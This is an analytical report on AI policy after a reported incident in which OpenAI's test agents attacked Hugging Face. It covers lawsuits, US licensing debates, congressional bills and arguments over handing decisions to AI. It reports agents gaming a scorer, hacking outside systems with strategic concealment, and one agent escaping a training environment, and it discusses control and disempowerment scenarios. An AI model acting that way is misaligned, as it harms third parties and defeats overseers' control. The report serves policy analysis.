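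California's rule on deceptive models stands out among the unclear cases because it could have required a report even though nobody was hurt. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not the company's safety controls, and that they did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The second argument is hard to square with OpenAI's description of the attack as a warning to the world. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders may never learn how OpenAI answered these questions.

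The Institute for Security and Technology's five-level scale also gives a mixed result. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the think tank identified two of its warning signs in the July attack: unauthorised acquisition of resources and pursuit of a goal in unintended ways. The scale's fourth level includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, both of which occurred in July. But it also includes widespread incidents in systems already in use, and these agents were in a test. Apollo Research's categories are easier to apply. The damage was probably well below $1.4 billion and people contained it, so Apollo would call the attack a deviation.

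### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires a death, so the state does not need to meet SB 53's definition of loss of control. The complaint still uses the phrase freely, referring to "these loss-of-control incidents" (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026), though most of them probably would not count as such under the state's own AI law.

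Bonta's central argument is that the attack, which OpenAI had called "unprecedented", was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Both descriptions can be true, since a company can foresee something that has never happened before. Bonta's best evidence is OpenAI's admission about what its staff saw in May. In OpenAI's favour, knowing that agents cheat is different from expecting 700 of them to attack another company. Even Cotra, who studies such risks, was surprised by the scale of what METR found.

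OpenAI acknowledges the attack, the signs in May and the safeguards it did not apply. In its lawsuit, the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings, misled the public about its safety practices and obstructed the investigation. No court has ruled on those claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. That would be a serious gap, though the count depends on how "losing control" is defined, and the published accounts don't make clear whether OpenAI used that phrase for all of these incidents.

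OpenAI replied that it was working on misaligned model activity and that the lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's cases support the claim that the problem is shared, but that claim could hurt OpenAI's defence because a common problem is easier to foresee than a unique one. However, Anthropic searched for its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, so they do not show that the industry understood the danger before July.

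The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also seeks court orders requiring OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and nuisance, so these orders could matter more than the penalties.

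### Australia and the EU

Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, according to Information Age, the government was planning a crackdown on AI. A legal definition that requires injury or very large losses would have excluded the breach that prompted this reaction.

In Europe, the label matters less than whether the law covers unreleased models. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, had said in September that the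 EU was already investigating. That seems to have been premature if it meant a formal case.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could point out that the agents reached real companies' systems. OpenAI could answer that it had designed a closed test. The argument for exemption is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents took part in the attack, if OpenAI had already released that model in the EU.

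The lawyers' argument is strongest for the research model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never intended to release. If the lawyers are right, the Act gives the Commission more power over the models that companies sell than over the more capable ones they are still testing.

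## US government oversight of model releases

A month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government had begun to decide who could use new AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to show officials their most capable models early, but stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The White House denies that it oversees AI models, while critics say it now licenses them. Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of "oversight", from audits to requiring government approval for each release.

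### What the June order asks for

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals mainly with hacking. It requires officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, and lets the head of the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

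Officials had 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although news reports such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described them as coming before public release. If the partners then had the model for three weeks before everyone else, the government could see it about seven weeks before the public.

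The order gives nobody the power to block a model's release. A developer that showed the NSA a model on 1 March could give it to partners on 31 March regardless of what the NSA had found. Under the order, the section on new models also cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later section preserves any powers agencies have under other laws.

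The administration had considered going further. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft from May contained the same disclaimer but allowed the government 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

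The first critics thought the order too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Another article in Just Security, an online law journal, replied in effect that Trump couldn't have done that by himself. The order invoked no statute that allows the government to license AI models, and the article predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to license them without such a statute.

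### Two models withdrawn and one held back

The Commerce Department got around this problem by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners rather than govern model releases. On 12 June, it used them to bar foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, explains that Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. A company with a public chatbot can't easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners may in practice block all users.

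Export law already works as a licensing system, because companies need a licence to share controlled technology with many foreign customers. The main statute also exempts the department's decisions from most of the judicial review that other agencies face. The government therefore had more power over Anthropic's models than the June order suggested, and Anthropic was less likely to get a quick remedy in court.

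According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), a report by the risk-analysis firm RANE, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to get the model to more people.

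In July the government's role reportedly widened from delaying access to models to choosing who got it. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the recipients themselves through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, their programmes for giving selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking skills. The June order had proposed that companies and officials choose partners together.

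Few people outside the administration defended how it had handled this. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, presented the ban as further evidence that companies and the public need more stable regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. By the end of June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry, who had backed Trump because he promised to leave them alone, were even longing for regulation like President Biden's.

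### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, agrees and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The view also appears on the right, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Its author predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as involuntary preapproval, and three weeks later declared the prediction correct.

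In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House said it was not conducting "AI model oversight", because such "overreach" would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". In July, a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

A licensing system normally requires developers to ask permission and lets an authority refuse it. The June order does neither, so the official's answer is correct if it refers only to the order. But the ban on foreign users shows that the government can take a model off the market by other means. Every developer now has to plan for that, and might well treat a government request as mandatory.

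Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, noted that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models had left open whether the government was singling the company out. This was plausible because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But officials then also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the government, so a grudge against Anthropic could no longer fully explain the government's actions.

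The critics are therefore right about June and July, although they are generalising from two companies. Since then, companies have released more capable models, but outsiders can't tell whether officials had to agree first. Calling this a "system" may also overstate how orderly it is, since a company that applies for an ordinary licence knows what it has to show, how long the decision should take and where to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes this point, calling the June withdrawal "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted arbitrarily and only after the release.

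Formal licensing would still face objections. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions. Officials might begin by asking for safety tests and later ask for changes to a model's answers about politics. RANE fears that restrictions will slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of improper demands, because a company could show a court that a demand was unlawful, but they would do much less to prevent delay.

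### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute but has not passed one. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the newest ones will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

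The oldest of the main proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

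The July bill would have overridden fewer state laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan has said they are still talking.

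Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three current bills with support from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

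Anthropic had also written a bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What triggers action | Who can stop a release | What must be proved | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
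| June 2026 order | The government, with classified hacking tests | A developer offers a model | Nobody, under the order itself | Nothing | Not addressed |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no licence | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, if the government asks | That the risk is imminent and catastrophic | Overrides some; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Signs that a model is dangerous | The government | That the model is dangerous, without a binding federal standard | Keeps them |
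| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Planned use inside or outside the company, or an emergency | The commerce secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders need a serious and immediate danger | Keeps them |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any planned release of an advanced model | The government, by withholding approval | The developer has to obtain approval | Keeps them |

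Suppose evaluators find that a finished model can break into hospital networks without human help. Under the June order, the government might learn this before anyone outside the company used the model, but it would need another law to intervene. Under Anthropic's bill, officials would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult when the model hasn't yet hurt anyone. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block the model as dangerous, though lawyers could dispute what "dangerous" meant. The SAFE AI draft would require the model to meet government standards before even the company's own staff could use it.

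The MONITOR Act differs most from Anthropic's bill in what happens when officials are unsure about a model. The MONITOR Act requires the developer to get approval, so doubt or a shortage of staff at the regulator keeps the model off the market. Anthropic's bill allows the developer to go ahead unless the government wins in court, so the model can be released despite these problems. Wrongly delaying a model loses its developer money and deprives users of any benefits it would have brought, while wrongly releasing one may harm people who never used it. Which rule is better depends largely on how severe the harm from a wrongful release could be and whether anyone could reverse it.

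### Unreleased models

Requiring approval only at release would not have covered the unreleased research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI draft handles this better because evaluators would test models before companies use them internally.

That draft bill would also let the federal AI testing centre use external oversight to require human oversight. The centre could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research.

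Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues reasonably call this delay the draft's biggest problem, since the events that produced these bills took less than nine months.

### Which kind of oversight each side wants

Politicians use "oversight" both for giving the government information and for letting it refuse permission. Obernolte's office used the word for a bill built around audits and reports. Schiff's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, promised "much-needed oversight" from a bill that requires permission. The White House used the word for what it says it doesn't do.

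The companies have mostly agreed to supply information and pay for audits. In September, after a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Political Wire, quoting Semafor, calls it nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan reports January deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord gives no official the power to act on problems the auditors find.

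Anthropic goes further in principle. Transformer reports that the company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though Anthropic's own bill would make that hard to do. OpenAI openly advocated licensing frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but in 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The company's 2026 proposals for federal law include private assessors and liability for severe harms.

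The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan because its evaluation requirement would depend on the federal testing centre keeping up with new models, and the centre is short of money and staff. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Supporters of private assessors disagree. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes them, argues in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers held accountable for real outcomes would cope better. That depends on who chooses the verifier, because one that often finds problems may lose customers if developers can choose another.

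Safety groups want the government, not AI companies, to set the rules. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They also wanted evaluators to examine models before companies used them internally. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would give companies a duty of care and let the government block models, but would also override state AI laws.

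The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the groups' test because it has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to their demands. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says she wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

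Legislators had been moving in this direction for some months. In September, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), and by December he was proposing to license the companies' models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a framework of six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

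### The charge of regulatory capture

Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Sacks thinks their calls for regulation should make people suspicious. In October 2025, while he was still Trump's adviser, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains influence over its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into adopting rules that large companies could afford and start-ups could not.

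Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by damaging them. He also pointed to the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. His second point is stronger because anyone can check it. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, and the original FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such rules are a poor way to keep out small competitors, though they could still burden a company about to become large.

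Political spending doesn't support Sacks's account very well either. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Meta, which has generally opposed strict rules, spent more than $24 million. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers who launched the political fund Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The fund wants a single national framework in place of varied state laws, and it campaigned against the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic was trying to buy influence over the rules, but the other side had several times as much money.

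The bill Anthropic circulated is more awkward for the company, but it suggests almost the opposite of what Sacks alleged. A company that wanted regulation to crush its rivals would probably have asked for strict licensing, but Anthropic's bill would rarely let the government block a model and would remove some state rules. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The bill suggests another form of capture that safety groups have long feared, in which large companies accept weak federal rules to avoid strong ones.

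Sacks has a financial interest too, since he invests in technology companies that strict rules might affect. But a claim from either side can be true even if the people making it profit from it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about the dangers of AI agents whether or not Anthropic gains from the laws that follow. The groups that wrote to the Senate would not sell more AI models if Congress did what they asked.

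### A framework the public can't read

The framework that could show whether the administration is licensing models is secret. The administration invited companies to review it at the start of August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress says officials reportedly finalised it that month but declined to publish it. In October, Conner still could not say which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

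The administration has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and criminals would learn which skills worry the NSA most. But officials could publish the procedure, including the deadlines, the name of the person who decides, and what happens if a company refuses, without helping hackers.

Those details would settle most of the argument over licensing. If a developer can ignore the government's advice without penalty, the framework only supplies information, as the White House maintains. If refusing means losing federal contracts or facing export controls, the developer effectively needs permission. Outsiders also can't check whether the NSA holds Anthropic and its competitors to the same standard, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives them particular reason to ask.

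On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot compel any government to do so. The US arrangement lacks this independence because the administration that tests the models also buys them for its own agencies, promotes them abroad and decides how much the public may know about the tests.

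## The debate over handing decisions to AI

The bills in Congress and the White House's framework are based on the assumption that people want to stay in charge of AI. In the autumn of 2026, AI executives and writers began arguing in public about whether they should stay in charge. In a New York Times interview on 18 November, Sam Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). An accidental transfer would be a loss of control, which laws and official reports try to define. A deliberate one is a handover, in which people choose to give AI systems lasting authority over major decisions.

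### From seizing power to receiving it

Warnings about superintelligence used to focus on systems that might take power against people's wishes. But an AI could also gain power without outwitting anyone, if people willingly put it in charge. This possibility began to seem urgent because many people in the industry expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. If they are right, people may soon have to decide how much authority to give systems whose work they can't follow.

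Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, introduced one of the debate's main terms, "silent consensus", in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. He used it to describe a shared view in the industry that AI will surpass people and increasingly run companies and governments. Ball rejects this view. He said that people hold it because they think the outcome is inevitable, and that many do not think the outcome is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published the text of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

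Ball's main fear, which he explained in August in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), is that people could lose their power even though they still vote. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so ordinary people have had something to bargain with. If machines can fight, administer and produce whatever the state taxes, rulers may no longer need the public's cooperation.

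In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reported hearing the consensus from a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence exists, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo calls the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI "handoverism". She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, so her essay is better evidence that some insiders think this way than of how many do.

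The debate turned to Anthropic on 25 November, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Citing anonymous people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also quoted an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

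Rival executives had been criticising the idea for weeks without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered the Axios report the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions faster. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do.

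### What Amodei had said before

The Axios headline referred to "surrendering human free will", but the article's first sentence referred to surrendering "some decision-making power", which is a very different claim. Amodei denied the claim in the headline. He could hardly have denied the one in the first sentence, because he had publicly defended a version of it.

Mills quotes him on four subjects. The clearest support for her account comes from a New York Times interview in February 2026, in which he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But she also reports that he expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions. That month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, but he was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude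 in such weapons.

The other two remarks are weaker evidence. In November 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would one day lead laboratory research, with humans taking their orders. The words Mills quotes are a forecast, though she summarises them as a statement that AI "should oversee research". In the last remark, from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined an economy where AI systems give resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". That would be a lasting transfer of authority over an important institution, but he listed it as one possibility among several, including a universal basic income, and warned that all of them had many possible problems.

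Amodei's record therefore shows that he favours letting AI decide in some safety-critical cases and has speculated about much more, but not that he wants AI to govern. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, similarly found in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial was consistent with everything he knew Amodei had said in public. He also suspected that "top AI executives" in the Axios report largely meant that the line came from OpenAI.

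The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's denial did not address his earlier remarks. He also spoke for himself, whereas the Axios report was mainly about his employees. Axios stood by its report. Jan Leike, a researcher who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, separately disavowed the silent consensus, but his and Amodei's statements don't establish what hundreds of their colleagues believe.

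Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Even if they have, Amodei's denial could still be true. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that can replace people, so Amodei can't build them and also claim to be leaving the matter to democracy. This objection doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, and it applies just as well to Altman and Wang.

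### Four things people call handover

Much of the quarrel arises because people use "handover" for at least four arrangements. A city ambulance service can illustrate all of them:

| Meaning | In the ambulance service | Who accepts it | Who rejects it or wants limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating a task | AI drafts next month's rota, and a manager can change it | Amodei, Mowshowitz and, in practice, every company that sells AI agents | Amodei wants limits on automated AI research and where job losses would be severe |
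| Letting AI decide in safety-critical cases | AI sends ambulances to calls because it saves more lives than dispatchers do | Amodei, in some cases | Critics cited by Mills, who fear a slippery slope |
| Giving AI lasting authority over an institution | AI sets the health budget, and the city council can't take the power back | The blogger Scott Alexander, on conditions; some Anthropic employees, according to Axios | Amodei, Altman, Wang, Leike, Ball and Teslo |
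| Losing influence gradually | Councillors still vote on the budget, but AI writes the plans, the forecasts and the reports they would need to question them | Nobody quoted here | Ball and the historian Yuval Noah Harari |

In the strict sense, handover means giving AI lasting authority. A gradual loss of human influence is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control. Harari's biggest fear is of this kind, that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

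Amodei relies on the distinction between governing society and completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026) that he added that people may want to keep doing some things AI does better, so that they still understand what matters to them. He also thought companies might have to slow or pause some automation to give society time to adjust.

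Delegating tasks to AI is different from giving it authority, but delegated tasks can add up to authority. If a city lets AI send out its ambulances and then dismisses its dispatchers, after ten years it may have nobody who can do the job. The council would keep its legal right to switch the system off, but people would die if it did, so it would have given AI lasting authority without voting on it. Central Command similarly found that it couldn't easily stop using Claude.

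According to The Straits Times, Amodei's own company, Anthropic, said that by September Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code and speeding up work on the next model. Earlier in November, the company had said it would be unsafe to let Claude build its own successor without substantial human supervision and understanding, 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬* (2026). A company can supervise code it did not write, but as the amount grows, supervisors have to take more of it on trust.

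People also mistake forecasts for proposals. Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors", but this prediction about power isn't necessarily a recommendation. Ball's silent consensus is also mostly a forecast.

### Better decisions and self-government

The first argument for handing decisions to AI is that it could save lives. Suppose that mistakes by a city's dispatchers cause 100 deaths a year and that an AI's mistakes would cause 20. Keeping the dispatchers in charge would then mean 80 avoidable deaths a year. Mills reports that supporters make the same argument about self-driving cars. In their view, once statistics show that the cars are safer, insisting on human drivers seems irrational or even unethical.

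Scott Alexander extends the argument to government. In a passage Teslo quotes, he writes that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was "fully aligned", meaning it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Human governments start wars, ignore famines and put off decisions about the future. If a wiser and kinder ruler were available, refusing it would mean accepting a great deal of suffering to stay in charge.

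But the ambulance case is persuasive partly because everyone agrees on the goal. A trial can show that AI dispatch saves more lives, but it can't show how much a city should spend on ambulances and how much on schools, because people disagree about what they want as well as how to get it. Even if an AI could predict the results of each budget far better than the council could, the council would still have to choose between them. Self-government also has value apart from its results. Most people would object to a stranger choosing their job or spouse, even if the stranger chose well.

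Mistakes about handing over authority are also harder to correct. If the dispatch system starts sending ambulances to the wrong streets, the city can bring back its dispatchers, provided it has kept some. But people who give an AI permanent control of the budget, the police and elections have no way to take it back if they change their minds. An AI that shared human values might return the power when asked, but nobody could force it to.

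Alexander's condition is therefore the weakest part of his argument. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, which gives little reason to think a developer could soon vouch permanently for a far more capable system. Alexander could reply that he would wait until someone could, in which case he and his critics would agree about what to do now.

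The case for letting AI decide is good where people share a goal, can measure success and can take the decision back, which is true of dispatching ambulances but not of governing a country.

### Whether the critics have a plan

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but doubts that the executives who reject it have an alternative. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, is worse or too unstable to last. In his view, most AI companies know that people don't want handover, have no better solution, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that wiser AI systems will help them find one.

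Competition is the main reason to expect instability. Suppose two companies have equally capable AI systems, but one requires a manager to approve every important decision and the other lets its AI act immediately. If the AI usually decides better than the manager, the first company will be slower and make more mistakes, and its owners will want to relax the rule. Governments and armies face the same pressure. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations tend to hand more and more of themselves over to AI whatever their original goals.

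Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has offered one of the more specific alternatives, in which people would use AI systems to monitor others and would keep well-behaved ones far enough ahead to contain the rest. He accepts that on the present path the plan will fail and people will quickly lose control. According to Mowshowitz, the plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

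Ball is more hopeful. He argues that believers in the silent consensus have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. Five or ten years ago, he says, they would have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. This is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but it's weak evidence about systems that outperform people at nearly everything, since nobody has built those yet. Ball concedes that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, which is the situation Mowshowitz has in mind, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

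His objection works against anyone who promises both to build superintelligence and to keep people in control of it, but it isn't a reason to favour handing decisions to AI. If people can't control superintelligence for long and shouldn't hand decisions to it, they have a strong reason not to build it until one of those things changes.

### Proposals to stop or slow down

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for almost exactly that a year earlier. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it "safely and controllably". Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

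"Controllably" is a demanding condition that would exclude Alexander's godlike ruler, however kind, but it doesn't specify who must be in control. A superintelligence that always obeyed one company or one president would arguably be controllable. The requirement for public support partly addresses this, but the statement didn't specify who would decide when either condition had been met.

Microsoft AI's draft code of September 2026 deals with technical control and requires that models never resist correction or shutdown. This rule would help a city that wanted to take ambulance dispatch back from an AI, as long as the city could still run ambulances without the AI. But a model could follow the rule perfectly while people came to depend on the model for everything.

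That same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down their most advanced work. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) noted that Amodei admitted researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. By its own account, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after one of its agents had got out of a training environment.

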